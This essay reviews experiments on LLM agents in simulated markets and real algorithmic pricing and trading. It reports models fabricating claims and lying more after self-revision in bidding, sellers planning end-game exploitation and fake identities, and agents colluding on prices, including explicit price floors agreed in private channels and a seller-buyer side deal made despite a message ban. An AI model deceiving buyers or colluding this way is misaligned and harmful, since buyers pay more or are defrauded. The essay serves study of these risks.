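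Fabrication was associated with bigger changes in the juror's belief, but so were some honest methods, such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Some of the fabrication was unintentional, because the models also got worse during training at recognising that such claims were unsupported. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for misconduct. Teaching the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. The same model played the juror and audited the claims, so the exact counts are less reliable than the direction of the change.

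### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent may also drop an unpriced quality by revising its own strategy, without selection or further training. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a bidding arena with 50 invented contracts. In one of them, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior one could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so each has a reason to lie. GPT-4o played both the client, who chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone, and an auditor, who compared those statements with the bidders' true abilities.

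After a session of bidding, each agent reviewed how it had gone and rewrote its instructions once. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the models' win rates rose from 2–10% before the revision to 20–48% after it. The share of their turns that contained a falsehood also rose, from 36–64% to 48–78%. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

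These agents already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision, and the share rose to 90% to 98% afterwards. In the neutral version of the experiment, where the researchers gave no guidance about honesty, the agents recognised all of their own deceptive acts when asked to assess themselves. This differs from the case of the silent calculators, which had no information about what the market rewarded.

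Some of the increase in win rates may reflect a difference in how the researchers ran or scored the tests, and the rise in deception could have the same cause. The "before" win rates are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal. In that test, the two bidders' win rates never added up to more than 16%, even though the client was told to name one of them the winner. When bidders debated over several turns, their win rates added up to 100%, as they should. A win rate of 48% is about what an average bidder would get in any two-way contest.

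Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revision on a smaller set of ten contracts, telling some agents to win without lying and others to win at all costs. When steered towards honesty, Gemini won every contract. But in its sessions and those of Kimi, another model steered this way, the auditor counted more than five false claims on average, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as a sign of the greater rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as the number of deceptive claims. The agents had apparently told more lies in fewer turns, so we can learn little from the test about how honest bidders would fare.

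The claim that deception transfers better to new situations also rests on little evidence. Qwen won all nine contracts it hadn't seen when it used strategies developed under deceptive guidance, and 67%, or about six of the nine, when it used strategies developed under honest guidance.

### When a market does pay for quality

Ordinary markets reward quality in three main ways. Buyers can return to sellers who treated them well, inspect what they are buying, and hold sellers liable for defects by law or contract. All three were missing from the token market, where every answer earned 100 units and nobody checked it. The market with fines had inspection and a form of liability, and its agents became accurate. El and Zou's buyers chose between two descriptions without seeing the product, and they couldn't complain, demand a refund or shop elsewhere next time. The arena's client never found out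 whether the winner could do the job. Bidders could challenge each other's claims in some tests, but a false promise carried no penalty afterwards. The experiments therefore show what happens when buyers can't respond to bad quality, but they don't establish how common such markets are.

Repeat purchases discourage cheating only if customers notice bad quality and have enough purchases left to make. Suppose a snack shop saves $2 by selling a customer yesterday's sandwich as fresh, and normally makes $1 of profit on each visit. If the customer has ten visits left and a 50% chance of noticing and leaving for good, cheating loses the shop an average of $5 in future profit, so honesty is more profitable. If the shop instead saves $2 by falsely calling the sandwich organic, and the customer has only a 10% chance of finding out and leaving, the expected loss is $1 and cheating is more profitable.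 On the customer's last visit, the shop has no future profit to lose in either case.

Agents seem to understand the last point well. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o sellers knew the quality of their goods and GPT-4o buyers had to rely on ratings. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the end of the game, and many also considered returning under a new identity to escape a bad reputation. The simulated marketplace in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) includes a deceptive seller that runs several identities at once.

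Buyers must also use what they learn. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied services such as repairs or medical care, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Four GPT-5.1 experts competed for four GPT-5.1 customers over 16 rounds. The experts could give a cheap treatment that fixed only small problems or an expensive one that fixed any problem. Unless the researchers asked them to care about customers, the experts nearly always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The customers paid attention to prices and kept going back.

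Letting customers recognise individual experts raised the four customers' combined earnings from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated objective, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when the experts were told to maximise their own payoff. That $55 was less than the roughly $102 the customers could have made by staying away. Reputation had more consistent benefits in comparable experiments with people.

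Inspection helps only if it covers what the buyer cares about. In another version, customers could see which treatment they received, and the expert had to charge the matching price. This stopped experts from charging for work they hadn't done, but they could still choose a cheap treatment that didn't solve the problem. Similarly, a shopper can see that a sandwich contains cheese but not whether the knife had touched peanuts.

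Liability was more effective. When Erlei and Meub obliged experts to solve the customer's problem in a single round, undertreatment became impossible and all the customers took part. In single rounds with neither liability nor visible treatments, customers had stayed away unless the researchers told the experts to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. Visible treatments also brought in customers when the experts had no stated objective, but those experts planned to cheat them. Under liability, experts still overcharged unless the researchers asked them to care about customers. Overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, without the loss in combined payoff that an unsolved problem causes.

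Lei and colleagues tested a milder form of liability, a warranty that sellers could choose to offer. A seller made $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 by selling a low-quality one as high-quality. A seller who offered the warranty put $8 at stake, and a deceived buyer could claim it for a fee of $1. If deceived buyers claim the $8 in a fraction c of cases, cheating under the warranty earns 6 − 8c dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honesty when c is above a quarter.

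With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales were counterfeit. With the optional warranty added, the average fell to 14.0 out of 462. Buyers' total gains almost doubled, from 776 to 1,485, and sellers' profits rose from 1,234 to 1,625, mainly because there was more honest trade. The researchers ran each version only five times, and the warranty reduced cheating much less when they told sellers that a price war was under way.

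A financial penalty may not change an agent's behaviour if the agent doesn't connect the penalty with what it did. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models write product listings under pressure to beat their rivals. Although the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false. Fabrication was negligible when a seller's product differed from everyone else's. Letting complaints lower a seller's rating, and therefore its sales, barely changed what the agents wrote on its own. Fabrication fell sharply only when the agents also received a note after each drop in their rating, prompting them to reconsider what they had just done.

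The note never mentioned honesty, and sellers whose ratings couldn't fall kept inventing features. When the lesson stayed in memory, the two models that had fabricated most, Gemma and Llama, cut their fabrication rates to 16% and 20%. Selection can work without that memory. If complaints cost dishonest sellers enough, they go bankrupt whether or not they understand why, as the agents that showed their working did in the token market.

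## What do profit-seeking AI sellers do to prices, rivals and buyers?

In some experiments, AI sellers keep prices well above the competitive level, and in others they undercut each other until most of them are bankrupt. Both failures occur even though all buyers can see a shop's prices, which are easier to check than the accuracy of its allergen advice.

### What a high price destroys

Suppose several agents sell identical desk lamps that cost them $50 each. Buyers purchase 2 × (100 − price) lamps a month, so they buy 100 lamps at $50 but only 50 at $75.

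| Price | Lamps sold | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 120 | $3,600 | −$1,200 | $2,400 |
| $50 | 100 | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| $75 | 50 | $625 | $1,250 | $1,875 |

Competition between sellers of identical lamps pushes the price down to about $50, which is what a lamp costs to supply, while a monopolist would charge $75. If the sellers collude and charge $75 too, buyers lose $1,875. Sellers receive $1,250 of that, or $25 on each of the 50 lamps they still sell. The other $625 goes to no one, because 50 people who would have paid between $50 and $75 go without a lamp. They valued it at $62.50 on average, $12.50 more than it costs to supply. A price of $40 also causes a loss, though a smaller one, because some people buy lamps that they value at less than the cost of supplying them.

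### How punishment keeps prices high

If two sellers both charge $75, each sells 25 lamps and makes $625 a month. A seller that cut its price to $74 would sell all 52 lamps and make $1,248. But if the rival responded by dropping to $50 for good, neither would make any profit after that, so the cut would gain $623 in the first month and lose $625 in every later month. A seller that cares about future profits therefore has reason to stay at $75, even if the two have never communicated. With five sellers, each makes only $250 a month at $75. A cut gains $998, which takes four months of lost profits to cancel out, so sellers in a larger group must be more patient to keep the price at $75.

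In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that fairly simple programs can learn to collude by themselves. Their sellers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates what each price will earn in each situation and updates the estimates as results come in. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that the programs learned to keep prices high and to answer a price cut with several rounds of low prices. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them. Other learning programs often settle near the competitive price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tried every pairing of seven such programs in a market for identical goods, and 25 of the 28 pairings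 had settled near that price after ten million rounds.

Language models don't need that kind of training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 sellers in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. The products differed slightly, so even the competitive price, 1.47, was well above the cost of 1. A monopolist would have charged 1.92. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds and could leave notes for itself. It was told to pursue long-run profit, and its instructions didn't mention collusion.

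Prices rose above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on a few words in the prompt. When the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. When it instead included an instruction to avoid "actions which undermine profitability", prices were higher still, and in some runs they exceeded the monopoly price. The agents with the second prompt already had the information that lower prices sell more, so the reminder gave that fact more weight in the agents' decisions rather than adding information. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the second version with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79.

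The researchers tested whether agents kept prices up for fear of a price war by rewinding the simulation and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. A sentence about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Fear of a price war therefore raises prices, but the effect is too small to explain most of the markup.

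The punishments were also mild, far milder than the threat in the lamp example. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents with the prompt that led to higher prices cut theirs by an average of about 1 cent in the next round, and agents with the other prompt by about a fifth of a cent. These agents seem to avoid price cuts without needing much of a threat.

Buyers can also collude, at the seller's expense. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5% of that value, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more auctions.

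### Agreements in words

Agents that can talk to each other can agree on prices directly instead of relying on signals. In a pricing game that Anthropic described in August 2026, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit selling goods that cost them all 10 wholesale. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. Agents running rival machines in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of the vending test, have also formed price cartels.

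The agents in Anthropic's game matched each other's prices to the penny without communicating directly, by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but the match alone is weak evidence, because fierce competition also drives sellers of identical goods to the same price. The more important measure is how far above 10 the prices settled, which Anthropic does not report. The explicit price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

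The online post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes similar agreements in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. The agents could send messages, but nobody suggested what to use them for. Sellers fixed minimum asking prices and took turns making the best trade. A separate model read the logs and scored how illegal the conduct looked. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta to 75% with Grok 4. These figures rest on one model's judgement, and all 13 models tested are now old. The prompt told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made the agents less careful.

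Some agents got around a ban on messages between sellers by making a deal with a buyer. One seller repeatedly asked for 40 while the buyer bid 64. The auction set prices at the midpoint, so the two traded at 52. The wide gap between ask and bid helped ensure that the auction matched them. A deal like this mainly hurts the sellers and buyers left out of it.

### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by each selling a different product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents that couldn't communicate choose how much to supply of two products, each with the same demand as the desk lamps. One firm could make the first product for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of the product it made more cheaply. Neither agent ever returned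 to a market it had left. Buyers' gains fell to about 73% of what they would have been under normal competition between two firms.

Given the demand curve, each firm makes 1,800 a round if it has one product to itself and charges the monopoly price of 70. A firm that re-entered the other market could have made an extra 200 before its rival reacted. But if the rival did the same and they competed in both markets, each would have made only 1,444 a round. The firm would then have gained 200 once and lost 356 in every later round, the same kind of choice the lamp sellers faced.

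Market division sometimes destroys little value. With these costs, complete monopoly would lower buyers' gains by a third but total welfare by only about 3%, because each product would come entirely from the cheaper producer. If both firms had costs of 50, total welfare would fall by about 16%. Lin and colleagues also found division when costs were equal, and when they were 49 and 50, where specialising saves almost nothing. But not all six models they tested restricted supply enough to hurt buyers.

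*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how restraint can develop step by step in a simpler quantity game. Two agents using Gemini each chose a quantity, and every unit earned 15 minus their combined quantity. Both began at the equilibrium quantity of 5, earning 25 each. One agent cut back to 4, the other followed a round later, and by round 5 both produced 3.75 and earned 28.1. When the researchers made one agent produce 5.625, the other retaliated by raising its quantity to 5, then stopped retaliating as soon as the first cut back. Restraint broke down again as the last round approached.

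Yao and colleagues call the outcome at 3.75 the social optimum, but they count only the agents' payoffs. If the agents are firms selling to the public, 3.75 each is what a cartel would choose. In that case, an evaluator who rewarded agents for cooperating in this game could be training them to collude.

### Five firms and a price war

In *Agent Bazaar*, a simulation published in May 2026, most sellers had the opposite problem. Its first market has five firms that sell an identical good for a year. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads, and sets its price daily. About 30 customers a day each compare a random sample of the firms and buy from the cheapest. If the five firms split the customers evenly, each sells about six units a day and must charge at least $1.33 to cover its costs. A firm that runs out of cash leaves permanently, and a 5% tax on cash makes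 it harder to save for bad times.

| Model running all five firms | Firms bankrupt, out of 15 | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 (87%) | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 (67%) | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | $1.94 |

These results come from the version in which each customer compares three firms. The Gemini and GPT firms undercut each other until most of them failed, and the survivors then charged more than three times their unit cost. The Sonnet firms kept a steady price without any agreement. It is hard to say whether $1.94 reflects healthy competition or mild collusion, since it is well above $1.33.

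The researchers ran each setting only three times. Firms in the same run rise and fall together, so "13 out of 15" is closer to three independent observations than to fifteen. The gap between Gemini and Sonnet is probably real, but the one between Gemini and GPT could easily be luck.

Collapse became more likely when customers compared more firms. Simple arithmetic helps explain why. If the five firms all charge different prices and have enough stock, 30 customers will divide themselves up as follows:

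| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A customer who sees only one firm buys there whatever the others charge, so a price cut attracts nobody. When customers see all five firms, one that charges a cent more than the cheapest sells nothing and still pays its overheads. Each firm then has a strong reason to undercut the rest. A firm can also fail without ever selling below cost if it stays slightly more expensive than its rivals for too long.

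### What decides between collusion and ruin

*Agent Bazaar* differs from the collusion experiments in several ways at once. It had more sellers than Fish and colleagues' market, and its sellers offered identical products and had no private channel. Each firm saw only three days of its own history, while the GPT-4 sellers saw 100 rounds. A firm nearly out of cash also has little reason to worry about later retaliation from rivals.

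In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed some of these conditions one at a time. Their sellers used DeepSeek-R1 models and couldn't communicate.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one told to care only about the present | 10% |
| Two agents told to care only about the present | about 0% |
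| Two agents, one with less access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

Two patient sellers keep prices high, but five don't, which fits the idea that sellers weigh the gain from undercutting against the punishment that follows. The price rise with three sellers fits less well, although those agents took longer to settle on a price. A private channel seems to let larger groups coordinate, since up to eight agents took part in Anthropic's game, but the comparison is rough because the models and markets differed.

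Visible prices increase competition when buyers can compare them, but make collusion easier when sellers can use them to detect and respond to a rival's price cut. Bichler and colleagues tested this with agents that used the same kind of model differently. Agents that saw every past price, including the rival's, and chose a new price each round kept prices high even when the goods were identical. Agents that received a periodic summary of their own results moved their prices close to cost. In tests that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Restraint also broke down in Yao and colleagues' larger groups when agents saw only the total quantity, although the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs.

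Sellers' profits also depend on which model they use. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in the same two-seller market as Fish and colleagues and scored their profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is monopoly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56, while Qwen-2.5 14B scored −0.30 and Llama-3.1 8B scored −2.20. By Fish and colleagues' figures for this market, a score below about −1.9 is a loss, so the Llama sellers were charging less than cost at least some of the time. Adding a third seller lowered Sonnet 4.5's score to 0.36.

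The same model can price above or below the competitive level depending on how its prompt is worded. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with Fish and colleagues' two prompts. Prices ended up above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the prompt about protecting profitability, but in only 29% with the prompt about undercutting, for which the average price was below that level.

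An owner might not choose the prompt that leads to higher prices. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given that prompt with one given the undercutting prompt, the undercutting agent earned more. An owner who expects a rival to keep its price high therefore has reason to use the undercutting prompt. If both owners do this, prices fall and buyers benefit.

Aggressive agents can also take business from slower programs. Against four standard learning algorithms, Bichler and colleagues' agents with summarised histories took 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by charging less. An agent that keeps its prices high can also be undercut. One fast-learning program priced just below such an agent and took 71% of the profit, until the agent stopped keeping its prices high and both sellers' prices fell.

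### Do buyers gain from a price war?

Selling below cost can benefit buyers. At $40 a lamp, buyers are $1,100 better off than at $50, and total welfare is only $100 lower. At $75, total welfare is $625 lower than at $50. A regulator who had to choose between a price war and a cartel would have good reason to prefer the price war, as long as it lasted.

In *Agent Bazaar*, the low prices didn't last. If customers pay $0.90 during a price war and $3.42 once only one firm is left, they pay less over the year than at a steady $1.94 only if the war lasts more than about 214 days. The firms' cash limits how long they can keep selling at a loss. The surviving firm also may not stock enough for everyone.

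This reply depends on nobody new entering the market. Bankrupt firms in the simulation never come back and no others replace them, so the survivor can charge what it likes. In an office building where somebody could open a snack shop within a week, a survivor charging $3.42 for something that cost $1 would soon face a competitor. AI agents should make entry easier, because an owner can set up a copy of a working agent quickly. But a newcomer still needs stock, premises and customers' trust, and it may hesitate if the last four shops went bankrupt. The objection that new sellers would enter is therefore fairly strong only where entry is quick and cheap.

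### Prompting and retraining the sellers

*Agent Bazaar* first tested a prompt meant to prevent collapse. It told a "stabilizing firm" to keep its price above cost, including overheads, and not to follow competitors' price cuts. The agent also reviewed its most successful past days. When each customer saw only one firm, three stabilizing firms out of five were enough to cut bankruptcies to between 13% and 20%, depending on the model.

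The stabilising prompt was much less reliable when customers compared prices. A firm that doesn't match its rivals' price cuts protects its margin on each sale but may not sell anything. When customers could see three firms, more than 80% of the Gemini firms failed with three of the five using the prompt, and the failure rate fell to 7% only when all five used it. GPT 5.4's failure rate was also above 80% with three stabilising firms, compared with 67% with none, though with three runs the difference may be chance. When customers could see all five firms, more than 65% failed with every model, even when every firm had the prompt.

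Retraining worked better. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, with reinforcement learning in markets where its opponents were untrained copies. They started with all five firms stabilising and reduced the number as the agent improved. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. Even ordinary competitors in these markets survived 68% of the time, up from 0% before training. But the markets ran for only 32 days, and the opponents didn't adapt. An agent that learned to exploit a rival's steady price might do to the trained model what the fast-learning program did to Bichler and colleagues' agent.

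A firm that holds its price and ignores rivals' cuts is behaving partly like a cartel member. The researchers' overall measure, the Economic Alignment Score, would not distinguish such a firm from a colluding one very well. It combines stability, resistance to fraud, survival and profit, but does not measure how much buyers pay for honest goods. Five firms that colluded at a steady $3 could score well on every part that concerns the first market. The retrained model scored 0.79, the highest of the 20 models evaluated, compared with 0.47 before training and 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6. This shows that the training achieved the researchers' aim, but not that total welfare rose.

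### Sellers with false identities

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* concerns fraud. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one dishonest agent controls several of the sellers under false identities. It advertises poor cars as better ones and gives each identity its own writing style. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a "mint" car worth $5,000 loses $40,000. Buyers rate sellers after each purchase, but when an identity's rating falls below 30%, the agent replaces it with a new one rated 80%. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The sellers in Lei and colleagues' online shop had considered the same tactic.

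The buyers resisted fairly well. When three of the twelve sellers were false, they took less than 5% of the revenue, and when nine were false, they took 10% to 17%. But honest sellers lost trade. Buyers made about ten bids a round with three false sellers and only about six with nine. Growing suspicion may explain part of the drop, and part must come from there being three honest sellers instead of nine. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while false sellers' ratings fell to between 40% and 50%, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently.

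A prompt helped here too, by telling buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, check the seller's rating and look for patterns across listings. With six false sellers, this cut their share of revenue by roughly 30% without reducing trade much, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Retraining added little. It raised the share of false sellers that the buyer detected from 88% to 92%, and the buyer still bought from them at a rate of 11%. The retrained buyer was also wary of honest sellers, buying from them only 17% to 33% of the time, so it gave up some of the gains from honest trade.

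## Have income-seeking algorithms already harmed real markets?

The cartels and price wars in these experiments cost no real buyer any money. But simpler programs have set prices and traded in real markets for years, and economists have measured some of the effects. The best evidence comes from fuel stations, stock exchanges and blockchains. Most of these programs only adjust one price or react to one kind of signal. Unlike agents built on language models, they can't follow general instructions or write to rivals.

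### Pricing software at German fuel stations

In 2017, software that learns from past sales and prices became widely available to German fuel stations. It earns its owner money by adjusting the pump price many times a day. Stations have to report every price change in real time so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study stations across the country from 2016 to 2018.

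The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017, when the software came onto the market.

An ordinary regression showed almost no effect of adoption on margins. But stations choose whether to adopt, and the adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors. If stations buy the software when a rival starts to reduce their margins, it will look less profitable than it is. The researchers therefore used the share of the same brand's other stations that had adopted as an instrument, meaning something that makes adoption more likely but shouldn't affect margins in any other way. For example, if a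 head office subsidises the software for all its stations, each station has a reason to adopt that is unrelated to its local market. The estimate would be biased if those brands had also changed their pricing in some other way at the same time.

| Stations | Change in margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 (about 9%) |
| Adopters with no rival in their postcode | No significant change |
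| Two-station postcodes where one adopted | No significant change |
| Two-station postcodes where both adopted | +3.2 (about 38%) |

If the software raised margins just by forecasting demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too. Their margins rose by an estimated 0.3 cents, give or take about 1 cent, which is too imprecise to show whether they gained. The difference between markets where one station adopted the software and markets where two did is much stronger evidence that it changed how stations compete.

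An invented example shows why both stations might need the pricing software. Suppose two stations each sell 300 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre, making €24 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes all the customers, it makes 600 × €0.06 = €36 an hour until the other matches the cut. Both then make €18 an hour for one hour, after which prices return to normal. If the rival takes an hour to react, the first station gains €12 and then loses €6, so the cut is profitable. If the rival reacts in five minutes, the station gains only €1 before losing €6. A station with fast software can therefore still profit by undercutting a slower rival, but neither station can profit this way if both have the software.

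The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. When both stations in a market had adopted the software, the chance that one would follow the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar rise for price increases. In two-station markets without the software, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about three days a month. This practically stopped where both stations adopted it.

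Margins rose clearly only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which looks more like the programs gradually learning not to compete than failing to learn that undercutting is profitable. If they had failed to learn this, margins should have been high from the start and perhaps fallen as the programs improved.

The causal claim is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Both stations had adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, and the 3.2-cent estimate is compatible with an effect of about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a revised analysis that counted fewer stations as adopters, about 20%. It found that margins rose by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted. The published version,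 by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), likewise finds that margins in two- and three-station markets rise only if every station adopts.

Hadfield and Koh cite the study as a real-world case of AI agents colluding. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the study's researchers never saw the software's code and don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved.

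Where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, pump prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Few people would drive much less because of €2, so most of the increase was probably a transfer from drivers to station owners, with little overall loss.

Suppliers say that some drivers benefit. Ulrik Blichfeldt, who runs the pricing company a2i Systems, argues in Oil & Gas 360's *Artificial intelligence is micro adjusting gasoline prices to capture daily margin* that its software lowers prices when price-sensitive customers are likely to drive past and profits from "people who don't care". The German data modestly support the claim that some drivers benefit, since the highest prices at stations without rivals fell by 1.2 cents after adoption.

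By early 2026, German petrol stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day. Since 1 April, a new rule has allowed them to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins*, found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre in the first two weeks, with no significant change for diesel. This estimate is much less reliable than the one for the software, because the study had no comparison group and the rule began during an energy crisis. It does suggest that making prices steadier won't necessarily lower them.

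### Races to trade first

On a stock exchange, speed can be profitable even if it produces nothing useful. Most exchanges trade continuously, meaning they process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. Firms called market makers earn money by constantly offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Investors pay the gap between the two prices, called the spread, for being able to trade at once.

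Suppose a market maker is offering shares at £10.00 when public news raises their value to £10.02. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price, a practice traders call sniping. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker has a one in ten chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise it loses 2p on every share it sells, and it has to charge investors a wider spread to make up for such losses.

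Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed continuous trading for this problem. Even if every firm sees the news at the same moment, one order has to come first, so there is always a prize for being slightly faster. Suppose ten firms share prizes worth £1 million a year, and a faster cable costs £80,000. If only one firm bought the cable, it could win almost everything. Once all ten have bought it, they share the same £1 million but have spent £800,000 between them. The prizes are a transfer from market makers, and ultimately investors, to whoever wins the races. The money spent on cables is wasted, unless faster trading has some other benefit.

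These races were hard to measure because ordinary market records leave out the losers' failed orders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, including the failed attempts. It found about 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won 82% of the races, and races made up about a fifth of all trading.

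The average race was worth only about £2, but the races in each stock added up to roughly £1,100 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races act like a tax of about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Eliminating races would make it 17% cheaper for investors to trade immediately. They put the total at stake in stock markets worldwide at around $5 billion a year.

These figures aren't equally certain. The races are in the exchange's records, so there is little doubt that they happened. The 17% is a calculation about what market makers would charge if they no longer faced sniping. The $5 billion extends nine weeks of London data to the whole world, and it measures the prizes rather than the waste. Newer data would help, but *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of Chicago's main futures exchange, points out that the exchange's public data leave out failed orders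 too. The study treats races as the leading explanation for trades a few microseconds apart but cannot confirm it.

Automated trading has also saved investors money. Aquilina and colleagues accept that moving from human to electronic trading has clearly lowered trading costs overall. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, and programs that buy a share where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive keep its price similar across them. But the race is over bringing prices into line a few microseconds sooner, and investors gain little from that.

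### Would batch auctions help?

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry them out together at a single price. The market maker in the example would usually have time to cancel its offer. If it failed to, the nine other firms would have to compete for the shares on price instead of speed, which would push the price towards £10.02.

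In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from holding an auction every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese stocks with Korean stocks over the same period. After the switch, market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and overall trading costs rose. Costs rose mainly for frequently traded stocks, as the theory predicts, and barely changed for less traded ones. The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, and the Korean comparison can only partly correct for that.

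Other analyses favour continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer at the quoted prices more than doubled after the switch to continuous trading and that spreads narrowed, although Citadel is a trading firm with an interest in the answer. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that small and medium-sized stocks became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. Faster traders captured more of the gains, while individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

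Aldridge's main objection to batching is that no new price can form between auctions, so news takes longer to reach prices. The delay matters more with Taiwan's five-second batches than with the tenth-of-a-second batches that Budish and colleagues suggested. Aldridge also cites a European review of existing periodic auctions, in which 99.9% of orders took their prices from other markets. Such auctions may protect traders from sniping, but they depend on continuous markets for their prices. The Taiwanese evidence therefore shows that continuous trading has a drawback, but not that very short batches would be better overall.

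### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies dropped as low as almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close, then recovered most of the sudden drop within about half an hour. A few shares briefly traded for a cent, and others for $100,000.

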